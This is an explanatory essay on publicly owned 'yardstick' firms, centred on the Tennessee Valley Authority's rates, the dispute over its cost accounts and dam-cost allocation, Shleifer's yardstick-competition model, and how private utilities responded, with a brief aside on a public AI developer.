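# Publicly owned firms as yardsticks for private competitors, from the Tennessee Valley Authority to AI

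## What a yardstick firm is and how it is meant to work

A yardstick firm is a publicly owned company that sells in the same industry as private companies and gives regulators, customers and voters something to judge those companies by. The name comes from American electricity politics in the 1930s. The best-known example is the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal corporation that Congress created in 1933 to improve navigation and control floods on the Tennessee River. The TVA also sold electricity from its dams, and President Franklin Roosevelt expected its rates to put pressure on power companies well beyond the valley.

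A public firm here means a government-owned and government-controlled firm that sells in a market. A private firm belongs to investors and exists to make a profit. In electricity, it is usually called an investor-owned utility.

### The power industry before 1933

*Power and Politics in the Tennessee Valley* (Neuburger, 2024) reports that 10.4 percent of American farms had electricity in 1930, compared with 84.8 percent of non-farm homes. By then, holding companies, which own controlling stakes in other companies, had taken control of the industry. At their peak in the late 1920s, the sixteen largest controlled more than three quarters of the country's generation. Three groups controlled 45 percent of it in 1932, according to *Electricity Restructuring Background* (Abel, 1999), and some groups had as many as ten corporate layers between the top company and the bottom one.

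The layers could raise customers' bills because a parent company could charge its own utility an exorbitant price for construction, fuel or billing, and the utility then recovered the charge through its rates. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) held hearings on these groups for seven years from 1928 and filled 96 volumes. It examined companies that issued securities against inflated asset values, affiliates that overcharged utilities, and corporate structures that hid the companies' dealings from state regulators.

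Those regulators were the state utility commissions. An electric utility usually had its territory to itself, so a commission set its rates in place of competition. The method came down to a sum:

allowed revenue = operating expenses + (rate of return × rate base)

The rate base is the value of the utility's property, and the rate of return is the percentage that investors may earn on it. Fainsod's 1940 article *Regulation and Efficiency* found that most commissions understood all these terms poorly. The courts entitled a utility to a "fair" return on the "fair value" of its property, and the Supreme Court tended to measure value by what it would cost to rebuild the plant. Commissions therefore made long appraisals that were speculative from the start and out of date once prices changed. The rate of return was close to a guess, though small changes in it were worth a lot of money. On a rate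 base of $100 million, raising the return from 6 to 8 percent adds $2 million a year, as much as inflating the base by a third.

Expenses were no easier for commissions to assess. They seldom had the means to investigate what it cost to distribute power, and they could not inspect the holding companies' books to check the fees charged to subsidiaries. When Missouri's commission tried to cut the fees that a telephone company paid to its parent, the Supreme Court said in 1923 that the commission was not the company's financial manager.

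Even a commission that set profits at the right level could miss the larger problem of inefficiency. Fainsod pointed out that an inefficient plant with high prices could generally earn as large a return on its rate base as an efficient plant with low ones, so customers might pay too much to a company that made very little profit. He wanted regulators to develop standards of reasonable expenditure, which he too called yardsticks. A public firm that runs its own plant and publishes its accounts is one way to get them.

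### The yardstick and the birch rod

Roosevelt set out his power policy in September 1932, when he was governor of New York and the Democratic candidate for president. In *Campaign Address in Portland, Oregon on Public Utilities*, Roosevelt (1932) accepted rate regulation in principle, but said that in practice utilities had often picked their own commissioners and that New York's commission had come to see itself as an umpire between the companies and the public. He cited a federal finding that ten groups served more than 42 million people, about a third of the country. He also pointed to the recent collapse of Samuel Insull's group of companies, which had taken more than $1.5 billion from investors. Most of his remedies were regulatory. He wanted utilities to disclose their finances and ownership, the federal government to control holding companies, and commissions to base rates on the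 money investors had prudently put in rather than on what the plant would cost to rebuild.

He then argued for a limited form of public ownership. He said private capital should go on running most utilities, but a community unhappy with its service or rates had a right to set up its own utility after a referendum. He compared this right to a "birch rod" in the cupboard, for use only when scolding had failed. Later in the speech he listed four government power developments: on the St. Lawrence, at Muscle Shoals on the Tennessee, at Boulder Dam on the Colorado, and on the Columbia. He said each would be a national "yardstick" that would prevent extortion and encourage people to use more power.

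The yardstick and the birch rod describe different mechanisms. A public firm serves as a yardstick when someone compares its rates with the private firm's, so it has to exist. The birch rod is a threat, and a town may get lower rates without ever building a power plant, simply because it could build one. Roosevelt did not keep the two apart. When he first used the word "yardstick" in the speech, he said that a community's mere ability to create one would in most cases guarantee good service and low rates, which is how the birch rod works.

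Both images are still in use. John P. Coyle, a lawyer who had represented nonprofit, consumer-owned utilities for 34 years, quoted the birch-rod passage to Maine legislators in support of a bill to create one for the state (*Testimony of John P. Coyle*, 2021). Welton, in *Yardsticking It to the Man, Then and Now*, describes the New Deal theory as an escalation. The public utility would first serve as a measure, then the threat of public power would discipline private companies, and if that failed, a public body would replace them.

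### Four routes from a public firm to private ones

A public firm might change private firms by comparison, by the threat of replacement, by competition for customers, or by setting a standard of practice. A government can use several of these at once, but they depend on different conditions, and one can fail while others work.

The simplest mechanism is comparison. Regulators and the public can use the public firm's costs and rates to judge what the service can cost, which the commissions had not known. Neuburger writes that the TVA's low rates were meant to shame companies that overcharged. For this to work, the two firms must do much the same job under similar conditions, or somebody must be able to correct for the differences. When a dam both generates power and controls floods, there is no obvious way to decide how much of the joint cost belongs to electricity. A public firm with cheap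 government financing will also look more efficient than it is. Neuburger cites a 1984 federal appeals court opinion that treated the yardstick idea as something of a failure because utilities' rates are so hard to compare. Somebody must also be able to act on the difference in rates, such as a commission that can order a cut or voters who can replace a commission that will not. Otherwise a utility whose customers have no alternative can endure the embarrassment and keep overcharging.

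The threat of replacement works when a private firm fears that a public one will take its customers or its whole business. In one version, franchise competition, public and private bodies compete for the right to serve a place rather than for individual households within it. The public firm need not exist yet, but the private firm must believe that it could. For that, the government needs the legal power, money and competence to take over, and the public must be willing to go through with it. Welton contrasts rural electrification in the 1930s with a takeover today. Rural electrification mostly reached farms that private utilities had declined to serve, so the companies had little to lose and their opposition stayed limited. A takeover today would strip a utility of profitable territory, and utilities have spent heavily to stop such campaigns. The more a utility stands to lose, the more it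 fears a takeover and the more reason it has to spend money resisting one. The threat must also be conditional, because a company that expects to lose its territory whatever it does has no reason to cut its rates and some reason to stop investing.

A public firm can also compete directly for a private firm's customers. The private firm then has to improve its offer or lose them, and nobody needs to read the accounts. Fainsod described something similar in industrial power. A factory that disliked its rates could almost always install its own generator, so a utility could keep its business only by charging no more than self-generation would cost. Households had no such option and risked paying more than their share of the common costs. A public firm can give every customer the factory's bargaining position only if its market overlaps with the private firm's, customers can switch easily, and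 the public firm has enough capacity to serve them. These conditions mostly fail where one company owns the only wires on the street.

Finally, a public firm's practices can become the standard that people expect of the whole industry. The firm tries something that private firms think too risky, and when it works, regulators or customers begin to ask why others do not do it. The example of the period was low rates that encourage people to use more power. Fainsod explained that private utilities hesitated to try them because demand might take a long time to respond, and a utility that lost money in the meantime had no legal right to recover it later. There was also little evidence about how lower rates would affect revenue. In a 1935 case the Supreme Court rejected an argument that lower prices would raise a gas company's revenue, because nobody had shown what the effect would be. A public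 firm can run that experiment at its own risk and publish the result, and by 1940 Fainsod could point to the Tennessee Valley as proof that demand might grow strikingly once people could afford appliances. A practice can spread in this way only if outsiders can see it and private firms can afford it. Usually a third party, such as a regulator, an insurer or a large customer, also has to demand that other firms adopt it, or it may remain one firm's habit.

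Roosevelt's government used several of these methods at once. *Franklin D. Roosevelt, Electric Utilities, and the Power of Competition* (Emmons, 1993) contrasts the New Deal's cartel-like policies in other industries with the "direct and indirect competition" it brought to electricity. Because the methods were used together, a fall in private rates after 1933 is not enough to show which of them was responsible.

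### Public monopoly, regulation and state shareholding

A public firm can be a yardstick only if there are private firms to compare with it, which distinguishes a yardstick from a public monopoly. Coyle notes that Nebraska has no investor-owned utilities. Public ownership there may serve customers well, but there is no private firm in the state for it to discipline, although regulators elsewhere can still look at Nebraska's rates. The distinction is less clear for the TVA, because a public firm can be a yardstick for its neighbours while holding a monopoly over its own customers. The TVA supplies 153 local utilities across 80,000 square miles and sets its own rates without an outside regulator's approval. Neuburger argues that it grew into a monopoly as resistant to competition as its private peers.

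A regulatory commission can order a private utility to cut its rates, and a court can enforce the order. A public firm has no such authority over its rivals. It can sell its product, publish its costs and set an example, but they may ignore it. Roosevelt wanted both regulation and public firms, and comparing private firms with a public one is a weak check without a regulator to use the results.

A government can also buy shares in a private firm. It then receives dividends and votes, and perhaps a board seat, but it has no separate firm whose costs it can compare with the private firm's or whose service it can offer to dissatisfied customers. Because it shares in the private firm's profits, it also has less reason to push them down.

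### How rivals respond

A public firm's effect on a market depends on how the private firms respond to it. An oligopoly is a market with so few sellers that each has to take account of the others' moves. Economists call it a mixed oligopoly when at least one seller is a public firm with a goal other than profit. In the theory, the public firm usually aims for social welfare, which is consumers' gains plus all firms' profits, minus any harm to outsiders. A firm's best response is the choice that best serves its goal, given what its rivals do.

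When a rival does more of something, a firm's best response may be to do more of it too, or to do less. Doing more is a matching response, and economists call the two firms' choices strategic complements. For example, if two petrol stations face each other across a road and one cuts its price, the other will cut too, because otherwise it would lose most of its trade.

Suppose a village eats a hundred loaves a day, forty from a public bakery and sixty from a private baker. If the public bakery raises its output to sixty, the private baker would have twenty loaves left over every evening, so she cuts her output to forty and the village still gets a hundred loaves. This is an offsetting response, in which a firm does less of something because its rival does more of it. Economists call such actions strategic substitutes.

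When private rivals match what a public firm does, its effect spreads across the industry and reaches customers it never serves. When they do the opposite, they offset part of its effect, or all of it, as in the bakery example. Rivals can match the firm on some of price, output and quality and offset it on others, even in a single market, so a public firm that succeeds in lowering prices might still fail to raise quality.

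Governments could apply the same idea to artificial intelligence by creating a public AI developer that trains and offers its own models alongside the private labs, the non-government developers of the most capable models. Its task would be to establish safety norms, which are practices for preventing harm that the industry expects or the law requires firms to follow. But the safety of an AI model is much harder to see and compare than an electricity rate, which is a number on a bill, so it is unclear whether the idea carries over.

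## Comparing costs: the TVA's rates and the dispute over its accounts

The TVA set its prices before it had generated any power. David Lilienthal, the director responsible for electricity, had chaired Wisconsin's utility commission. In September 1933 he published rates about half those usual in the country. Financial History (2022) explains that he based them on the costs he expected once cheap power had raised demand and the plants ran at their best level, rather than on the TVA's costs at the time.

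### The bet on higher use

Jenness (1938), in *Economic Aspects of the Federal Government's Power Program*, a Boston University thesis, gives the standard residential schedule from the TVA's contract with Dickson, Tennessee:

| Monthly use | Price per kilowatt-hour (kWh) |
|---|---|
| First 50 kWh | 3 cents |
| Next 150 kWh | 2 cents |
| Next 200 kWh | 1 cent |
| Next 1,000 kWh | 0.4 cents |
| Above 1,400 kWh | 0.75 cents |

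A TVA household using 100 kWh a month paid $2.50, or 2.5 cents per kWh. The national average in 1933 was 5.52 cents, according to the TVA's annual report for 1949. Jenness also found that the TVA charged less than well-regarded private companies. For 50 kWh a month its customers paid $1.50, while Detroit Edison, which she considered well managed, charged $2.50. Hartford Electric Light, which was trying promotional rates of its own, charged $2.46.

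These prices were a gamble. The valley's main private supplier was Commonwealth and Southern, a holding company whose average customer there used about 735 kWh a year at 5.2 cents per kWh and paid about $38. On the TVA's schedule, the same household would pay about $21, or $30 if it raised its use to 1,200 kWh, the level Lilienthal had in mind. It would have to use about 1,600 kWh, more than twice its original amount, to bring in the same $38.

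Lilienthal could hope to manage with less revenue per household because most of the cost of a power system is fixed. A dam and a line cost nearly the same to run however much electricity they deliver. According to Jenness's figures, output at Wilson Dam, the government dam at Muscle Shoals that the TVA took over, rose from 122 million kWh in fiscal 1935 to 467 million in 1936, while the cost of operating and maintaining the plant rose by only a quarter. The cost per kWh, excluding capital, fell by two thirds. But customers of the towns and cooperatives that distributed TVA power used only about 33 million kWh in 1936, so they accounted for little of the saving.

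Households responded by using more electricity. Financial History reports that annual use doubled between 1933 and 1936 in most of the areas the TVA served. But revenue per household took more than a decade to return to its 1933 level, even without adjusting for wartime inflation. The TVA's 1949 report estimates that the average household in its area paid $35 for electricity in 1933. It paid $28.62 in 1940, when it used 1,331 kWh, and $36.51 in 1947, when it used 2,197 kWh.

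The TVA sold most of this power wholesale, through town-owned systems and cooperatives. In October 1933 Wendell Willkie, the president of Commonwealth and Southern, offered to buy all the power the TVA's plants could generate for about $500,000 a year. According to Financial History, Lilienthal responded by announcing a contract with the town of Tupelo, Mississippi. Service there began on February 7, 1934, after an older contract supplying Wilson Dam's power to a Commonwealth and Southern subsidiary expired.

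A contract of this kind set both the price the town paid the TVA for power and the prices it charged its customers. Dickson paid 90 cents a month for each kilowatt of its demand, plus 0.4 cents per kWh for the first 100,000 kWh and less for the rest. The TVA also supervised the town's accounts. In May 1936 the TVA estimated that customers in Tupelo and five other towns were paying $54,647 for power that would have cost them $123,810 at their former rates, a saving of 56 percent.

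### What the private companies objected to

The law that created the TVA provided for a comparison of costs. According to the U.S. Code, it required the board to keep complete accounts of what it cost to generate, transmit and distribute power, for the use of Congress, federal and state agencies, and the public. Private companies already had an objection to such comparisons. Time's 1933 report *T. V. A. Rates* describes the usual complaint that government businesses pay no taxes or interest and set nothing aside for depreciation, the gradual wearing out of their plant. It adds that the TVA was trying to answer this complaint in advance.

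It did not succeed. Jenness compared the TVA's accounts for fiscal 1936 with those of the three Commonwealth and Southern companies in its territory, and found the same gaps:

| Share of revenue, 1936 (percent) | TVA | Alabama Power | Georgia Power | Tennessee Electric Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes | 3.9 | 14.2 | 10.6 | 16.8 |
| Interest | 0 | 25.9 | 23.6 | 18.1 |
| Depreciation | 0 | 9.5 | 6.5 | 8.4 |
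| Total | 3.9 | 49.6 | 40.7 | 43.3 |

These costs took between 41 and 50 percent of the private companies' revenue. Time reported in 1938 that the TVA's wholesale rates were about 60 percent of private ones. A private company that didn't have to cover interest, depreciation and most of its taxes might have cut its rates by about as much, so the gap doesn't prove that private companies were inefficient.

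The utilities had further complaints. The TVA paid reduced freight rates on construction materials and no postage, and the Treasury covered its insurance. Towns could get federal grants for 30 to 40 percent of the cost of a distribution system. Willkie had protested in the 1933 congressional hearings against letting the TVA distribute power at all, and in a 1937 newspaper advertisement he called it subsidised competition.

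Gaps in the TVA's published accounts made the comparison harder than necessary. Twenty-three towns, cooperatives and temporary operations were distributing its power in mid-1936, but its annual report gave statements for only nine, all profitable. Jenness wondered whether the other fourteen were losing money.

Commonwealth and Southern's accountants tried to add up the revenue and costs of the whole system. They calculated that the average customer brought in $42.30 in fiscal 1936, while operating expenses came to $29.00 per customer. Fixed charges on the lines and other distribution equipment added $34.50, at the 7.5 percent a year that Lilienthal had given Congress to cover interest, depreciation and taxes. Buying the power at his own figure of 0.4 cents per kWh, with an allowance for line losses, added $9.68. Costs therefore totaled $73.18, leaving a loss of $30.88 per customer.

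The calculation is fair for 1936, but Lilienthal had never promised that his rates would cover costs so early. He had set them for a mature system, and in 1936 the TVA was still building rural lines ahead of demand. He told Congress that the power program would eventually earn 3.5 percent for interest, 3 percent for depreciation and 1 percent for taxes. His side also argued, reasonably, that income tax is a charge on private profit, which a public firm selling at cost does not make.

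Later figures support both sides of the dispute. The TVA's annual report for 1936 showed net income of $612,291 from power. Official figures compiled later, which counted all expenses, put it at $31,045 and showed losses of about $310,000 in each of the next two years. The power business then made a profit every year from fiscal 1939 to 1950. Whether those profits were a good return depended on how much had been invested in power, including power's share of the cost of the dams.

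### Forty percent of the joint cost

The dams served navigation and flood control as well as power, and the 1933 Act left the TVA itself to divide their joint cost among the three purposes. According to *Tennessee Valley Authority Program*, an official account written after the war, the first allocation report dates from 1938. So for five years the TVA sold power at yardstick rates without telling the public how much of the dams' cost those rates had to cover.

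In court the TVA had good reason to play down power, because its constitutional authority rested on navigation and flood control. In January 1938 three federal judges accepted that its work on the river mainly served those purposes. This argument protected the TVA against the utilities' lawsuits, but Jenness saw that it weakened the TVA's claim to be a yardstick. If power was a by-product, the TVA needed to charge it only with the cost of the powerhouses and generators, whereas a comparison with private companies required charging it with part of the cost of the dams too.

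Arthur Morgan, the TVA's own chairman, made a harsher accusation. He charged that Lilienthal wanted to assign most of the TVA's expenses to navigation and flood control, which would make the yardstick a "subterfuge". Morgan was a civil engineer who wanted to cooperate with the private companies, and Invention & Technology's *Crisis Behind The TVA* traces his quarrel with Lilienthal to their first meeting in 1933. By March 1938 Morgan was publicly accusing his fellow directors of dishonesty.

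Roosevelt summoned all three directors to hearings and removed Morgan that month. In *Transmittal to Congress of the Record of the Removal of the Chairman* (1938), he told Congress that Morgan had repeatedly refused to produce facts to support his charges. But Roosevelt had limited the hearings to the directors' conduct and excluded TVA policy, so they did not settle whether Morgan was right about the accounts.

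While a joint committee of Congress prepared its inquiry into the matter, Roosevelt sent Congress the allocation report. The TVA had spent $94.1 million on Wilson, Wheeler and Norris dams. It assigned $49.4 million of this, or 52 percent, to power. That amount included the $24.0 million spent on power alone and 40 percent of the costs shared with the dams' other purposes. Time wrote that this was less than the utilities wanted but more than they had expected the TVA to admit.

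These figures imply a joint cost of about $63.5 million. Power's share of the total cost would have been 25 percent if it had been charged none of the joint cost, and 93 percent if it had been charged all of it. Few people defended either extreme. *Allocation of the Tennessee Valley Authority Projects* (1943), an engineering paper, argued that the choice of method mattered less than it seemed, because even a large change in how the TVA split the joint cost had a much smaller effect on each purpose's share of the total. That is true of these dams up to a point, but charging power 50 percent of the joint cost instead of 40 would still have raised its total by 13 percent, a substantial change for a firm meant to serve as a yardstick.

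The TVA considered thirteen methods of dividing joint costs and adopted one called alternative justifiable expenditure. This method starts with the estimated cost of building a separate system for each purpose. For the sixteen dams in operation in 1945, the estimates were $225.5 million for navigation, $227.7 million for flood control and $374.9 million for power. The TVA then subtracted what it had spent solely on each purpose, leaving $184.3 million, $180.4 million and $246.3 million. These remainders were the most that each purpose could contribute to the joint cost before a separate system would have been cheaper. The TVA divided the joint cost in proportion to them, rounding the shares to 30, 30 and 40 percent.

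This is a sensible rule, and Tijs and Driessen later showed that some of the TVA's methods from the 1930s were rough forms of a cost-sharing rule they had developed using game theory. But the TVA's rule depends on estimates for three systems that nobody built, and the TVA accepted that the result rested on informed judgement. Critics attacked the inputs, and FEE, a free-market foundation, pointed out that the TVA had valued its flood protection in the Tennessee Valley at about $36 million but had charged $153 million of construction to flood control by 1947. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since official estimates also counted floods prevented on the Ohio and the Mississippi, but it shows how much two reasonable-looking valuations could differ.

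The committee reported in 1939. Its majority, five Democrats and one Republican, found that the TVA had carried out its main purposes honestly and efficiently, and that Morgan's charges were "without foundation", as Time reported. The inquiry made the allocation public and cleared the directors of bad faith, but it could not prove that 40 percent was the right share, because several shares were defensible.

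### How far the assumptions can move a cost

A hypothetical dam shows how much these choices matter. Suppose its joint costs are $30 million, its power equipment costs $10 million, and it generates 400 million kWh a year. If power carries 40 percent of the joint costs, the investment charged to it is $22 million, including the equipment. With capital at 3.5 percent, the annual capital charge is $770,000, or 0.19 cents per kWh. If power carries all of the joint costs and capital is at 7 percent, the charge is $2.8 million, or 0.70 cents per kWh.

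| Capital cost per kWh, invented dam | Capital at 3.5% | Capital at 7% |
|---|---|---|
| 40% of joint cost charged to power | 0.19 cents | 0.39 cents |
| All joint cost charged to power | 0.35 cents | 0.70 cents |

The highest figure is more than three and a half times the lowest for the same dam and output. In this example, the interest rate matters slightly more than the allocation, which got most of the attention in 1938. Mason (1936), an economist writing on the TVA's power program, treated the two as separate problems.

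People disagree about which interest rate to use. A government can borrow at a lower rate than a power company can, and some consider this a genuine advantage of public ownership that a yardstick should reflect. Others argue that lenders accept the low rate only because taxpayers stand behind the loan, so the risk has moved to taxpayers and should be counted. The Heritage Foundation's *Time for the Sun to Set on the Tennessee Valley Authority*, which argues that the government should sell the TVA, objects that the TVA paid no interest on its appropriations from 1933 to 1959. That is too little on either view, because the government itself had to pay interest to borrow.

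The figures in the table also depend on sales, and all of them would double if the invented dam could sell only 200 million kWh. The *Wall Street Journal* criticized the 1938 report for assuming that the TVA would find buyers for all its power. The newspaper said that the TVA could do so at that time only by taking business from private utilities.

The dispute over the TVA's accounts mattered more for wholesale power than for household bills. Commonwealth and Southern calculated that in 1936 wholesale power made up only $9.68 of the $73.18 cost of serving a customer. If a stricter allocation had doubled the price of wholesale power, the total would have risen by 13 percent. Most of the money went on local distribution, which involves no dam and is much the same job for a town as for a private company. The towns that distributed TVA power were therefore a better yardstick for household rates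 than the dams, after adjusting for the towns' grants and lower taxes.

### Shleifer's model

In the 1930s nobody had worked out exactly how a regulator should use one firm's costs to discipline another. Shleifer (1985) proposed a rule for this in *A Theory of Yardstick Competition*. The rule gives a regulated monopoly the incentive to cut costs that Fainsod had found missing, because lowering its own costs no longer lowers the price it can charge.

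Shleifer considered a number of identical firms, each with a monopoly in its own area. The regulator sets each firm's price at the average unit cost of all the others:

p_i = (sum of c_j for every firm j other than i) / (n − 1)

Here p_i is the price that firm i may charge, c_j is firm j's cost per unit, and n is the number of firms. The formula leaves out firm i's own cost, so if the firm lowers that cost, its price stays the same and it keeps the savings.

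Suppose three utilities each sell 100 million kWh a year at a cost of 5 cents per kWh, and each may charge the average cost of the other two, which is also 5 cents. If one cuts its cost to 4 cents, it can still charge 5 cents, so it earns an extra $1 million a year. The other two may now charge only 4.5 cents, the average of 4 and 5, and each loses $500,000 a year until it cuts its own costs. Once all three have reached 4 cents, they all charge 4 cents, and customers get the whole benefit.

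The model also says how far the firms will go. Let R(c) be what a firm must spend to bring its unit cost down to c, and let q be the quantity it sells. Its profit is

(p_i − c_i) × q(p_i) − R(c_i) + T_i

where T_i is a fixed payment from the regulator, equal to the average that the other firms spent on reducing costs. The firm cannot influence p_i or T_i, so it chooses only c_i, and it does best where −R′(c_i) = q(p_i). In words, it goes on spending until one more dollar would save only a dollar in production. This is also the efficient level for society. The regulator does not need to know how to run a power plant or how much waste there is to remove, which is why Regulation Body of Knowledge's *Yardstick Regulation* lists a smaller information advantage for firms among the benefits. Shleifer noted that Medicare, the American public health insurance for older people, used a similar scheme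 when it paid hospitals by type of diagnosis.

The rule works only if the firms are comparable. Suppose two utilities are as efficient as they can be, but one serves a city at 4 cents per kWh and the other serves mountain villages at 6 cents. If each received the other's cost as its price, the city company would make 2 cents on every kWh without any effort, and the mountain company would lose 2 cents until it went bankrupt. Shleifer proposed correcting for differences the regulator can observe. If records from many companies show how much mountains add to costs, the regulator can predict what an average company would spend in that terrain and set the price accordingly. The correction does not help with differences the regulator cannot see or measure. A company with high costs will always blame such differences, and a regulator who keeps giving way is back to paying whatever the company spends.

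Collusion can also defeat the formula. If all the firms agree to keep their reported costs at 5 cents when they could manage 4, they all keep a price of 5 cents. The formula does little to break up such an agreement because a firm's report affects only its rivals' prices, so the firm gains nothing directly by being honest. In a study of two identical firms that face each other repeatedly, Chong and Huet (2006) found that collusion is harder to sustain when the regulator rewards the firm that tells the truth.

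### What a single public yardstick can measure

With one public firm and one private firm, Shleifer's formula sets the private firm's price equal to the public firm's cost. The private firm still has an incentive to cut costs, since it keeps whatever it saves. It would also find it harder to collude with a public firm that has no interest in high prices.

However, a single yardstick is less accurate. If a regulator averages the costs of ten firms, a half-cent error in one of them moves the price by only a twentieth of a cent, but with one yardstick it moves the price by the full half cent. In the example of the invented dam, the choice of interest rate and cost allocation alone could produce a half-cent error.

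Private firms under Shleifer's rule would want to overstate their costs, whereas a public firm set up to show that power can be cheap has a political reason to understate its own. The TVA's directors decided how much of the cost of the dams to charge to power, so they were setting the benchmark themselves. Shleifer's rule also puts no pressure on the public firm to control its costs if the government sets its rates separately. If the public firm becomes wasteful, the regulator will set too high a price for the private firm.

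The comparability condition, which applies to an AI developer as much as to a power company, helps to sort the complaints against the TVA. Outsiders could observe the differences in taxes, interest and depreciation, and Jenness compared them using published accounts. A commission could have added these differences to the TVA's costs before comparing its rates with a private company's. It could not have corrected for the joint cost in the same way, because no record contained the true figure. Financial History calls the yardstick "controversial and unworkable", which is fair for the cost of power at the dam but too harsh for local distribution, where a commission could have made a useful comparison. However, no commission was required to make one, and Shleifer's rule works only when a regulator imposes the result.

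## The threat of replacement: what private utilities did when the TVA arrived

A private utility could lose its customers to the TVA even while disputing the TVA's accounts. If a town built or bought its own wires and signed a contract with the TVA, the company that had served it lost its business there, whatever the true cost of power from the dams. Between 1933 and 1939 the federal government made this a practical choice for towns in the valley. The private companies responded with lawsuits and lower rates, and the main one in Tennessee eventually sold its business.

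### How a town could leave its utility

Four private companies served the valley in the early 1930s, each a subsidiary of either Commonwealth and Southern or Electric Bond and Share. Neuburger explains that in most places these companies owned the power plants, the long-distance lines and the local wires. A few towns ran their own local systems but had to buy power from the same companies. A town that wanted to break away therefore needed another supplier, and usually also its own wires and the money to pay for them.

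The 1933 Act required the TVA to give preference to states, counties, towns and nonprofit cooperatives when it sold power. A private company could still buy power to resell at a profit, but its contract had to let the TVA cancel on five years' notice if public bodies needed the electricity. Congress had attached a similar preference to power from irrigation dams in 1906. Schmalensee (2016) argues in *Socialism for Red States in the Electric Utility Industry* that these clauses gave towns a strong incentive to set up utilities, because only a public or cooperative system had first claim on cheap federal power. He reports that more than 550 elections on municipal ownership took place across the country between 1934 and 1939. Private companies won some of these elections, but each one put a company's business in that town at risk.

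The federal government also provided the money. The Public Works Administration (PWA), the New Deal's construction agency, lent towns money and gave them grants for up to 40 percent of the cost of a new system. In August 1935 Congress let the TVA lend money to towns and cooperatives that wanted to buy private lines. Jenness adds that the TVA could now build lines alongside a private company's without first trying to buy the company out.

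The grants gave a town a strong bargaining position. If a company's local lines would cost $1 million to duplicate, a town with a 40 percent grant could build its own for $600,000 and had little reason to offer the company more. A company that refused to sell risked being left with lines that hardly anyone used. Knoxville threatened to build duplicate lines with PWA money, and its supplier, the Tennessee Public Service Company, sued. In 1936 the Tennessee Supreme Court upheld the city's right to acquire and run a distribution system, and the company then agreed to sell its facilities to Knoxville and the TVA.

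The TVA also published the terms on which it would expand, which Arthur Morgan set out in articles in the magazine *Survey Graphic* that Jenness reproduces. Within the region it planned to serve, the TVA would take harm to a private utility seriously but would not treat it as "the determining factor". The region was to include Chattanooga and Knoxville, and eventually a larger city such as Birmingham, Memphis, Atlanta or Louisville. Outside that region, the TVA would normally not expand, but it would consider applications from places where rates were unreasonably high or regulation had failed.

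Companies outside the TVA's region could hope to keep it away by charging less. Those inside the region had more reason to fight, because they could lose their business even if they cut their rates.

### Four years of lawsuits

The companies first tried to divide the territory by agreement. *Tennessee Valley Authority 1933-1939* dates the contract with Commonwealth and Southern to January 4, 1934. The TVA would buy some of the company's lines, and in return it promised not to serve the company's existing customers outside the purchased area. Electric Bond and Share made a similar deal. Neuburger writes that the arrangement faltered when the companies discovered how well lawsuits could keep the TVA out.

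The lawsuits began in September 1934. The following February a federal judge in Alabama ruled that the TVA's power business was unconstitutional. An appeals court reversed him, and in 1936 the Supreme Court agreed that the government could sell surplus power from Wilson Dam. That decision left the newer dams open to challenge, and in December 1936 another judge issued an injunction that stopped part of the power program until an appeals court lifted it.

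Two more Supreme Court decisions settled the matter. In 1938 the Court dismissed a challenge to the PWA's loans and grants, and in January 1939 it dismissed the companies' case against the TVA. The Court gave similar reasons in both cases. A utility without an exclusive franchise had no legal right to be free of competition, so it could not sue merely because a public body was about to compete with it.

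The companies eventually lost their lawsuits, but they had gained more than four years. During that time, a town could not be sure that the courts would let the TVA supply it, which made the threat to replace its existing utility less credible. The TVA's power sales fell from 732 million kWh in fiscal 1937 to 699 million in fiscal 1938, though a recession may explain some of the drop. Sales reached 3.6 billion kWh in fiscal 1940, when the TVA was free of the lawsuits and had taken over the power supply in most of Tennessee.

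### The sale of Tennessee Electric Power

By early 1938 Wendell Willkie had concluded that the private companies could not stop the TVA. Financial History reports that he offered to sell the TVA all of Commonwealth and Southern's operating companies in the valley if it stayed within that area. Lilienthal refused, but agreed to discuss the Tennessee Electric Power Company. Willkie asked for $90 million and Lilienthal offered $57 million. They settled on $78.4 million in February 1939, a month after the Supreme Court's ruling.

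Twenty-four towns, including Nashville and Chattanooga, and eleven cooperatives joined the contract that May. The TVA took the power plants and transmission lines, and the towns and cooperatives took the local wires. At the August handover, the TVA paid $44.7 million and the towns and cooperatives, by then 33 in all, paid the other $33.7 million. Time reported that Lilienthal had told Roosevelt there would be no more big private utilities in the valley.

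Commonwealth and Southern probably got a better price by fighting. Neuburger repeats a claim that the litigation, nicknamed the "thirty million dollar yell", let the company sell for double the price originally negotiated. The gain over Lilienthal's 1938 offer was smaller, about $21 million. The final price was also well below the $100.7 million of fixed capital on Tennessee Electric's books in 1936, although utilities' books often overstated the value of their property. For a company that expected the TVA to replace it anyway, spending on lawyers may have been a better investment than cutting rates.

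### What happened to private rates

The companies cut their rates while the lawsuits continued. Financial History reports that Alabama Power and Tennessee Electric Power lowered theirs by an average of 30 percent, and that their customers used more electricity as a result. According to a newspaper advertisement of Willkie's that Jenness quotes, the average household price across Commonwealth and Southern fell from 5.19 cents per kWh in 1932 to 3.43 cents in November 1936, a drop of 34 percent.

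An average price of this kind can fall even when a company does not change its rates, because most companies charged less for each additional block of electricity. On the TVA's own schedule for Dickson, a household using 50 kWh a month paid an average of 3 cents per kWh, and one using 100 paid 2.5 cents. A family that bought a refrigerator and doubled its use from 50 kWh would have lowered its average price by 17 percent without any rate cut.

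Prices were also falling in places far from the Tennessee River. The TVA's 1949 report and the Edison Electric Institute, the private companies' trade association, give these averages for households:

| Average household price (cents per kWh) | 1933 | 1940 | 1949 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TVA area | 5.8 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| Alabama | not given | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| United States | 5.5 | 3.9 | 3.0 |

In 1940 Alabama's households paid about 31 percent less per kWh than the national average, but still more than households in the TVA's area. The 1933 figure for Alabama would show whether electricity there was already cheap before the TVA arrived. If Alabama's households paid about 5.2 cents per kWh in 1933, the 1932 average for the whole Commonwealth and Southern system, their average price fell by 48 percent by 1940, compared with 29 percent nationally. But part of Alabama bought its power from the TVA, and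 the state's households used almost a third more electricity than the national average, which would have lowered their average price anyway.

Commonwealth and Southern itself could have supplied a better comparison. It owned utilities in the North as well as the South, and by Willkie's account they all followed the same sales policy, but the TVA could replace only the southern ones. If the southern companies had cut their rates much more than the northern ones, that would be good evidence that the TVA was responsible. Willkie's figure combines them. Jenness did compare some of the companies, but on sales, profits and securities instead of rates:

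| Change from 1933 to 1936 (percent) | Electricity sold | Net income |
|---|---|---|
| Alabama Power | +38 | +11 |
| Georgia Power | +40 | 0 |
| Tennessee Electric Power | +86 | +18 |
| Central Illinois Light | +47 | +14 |
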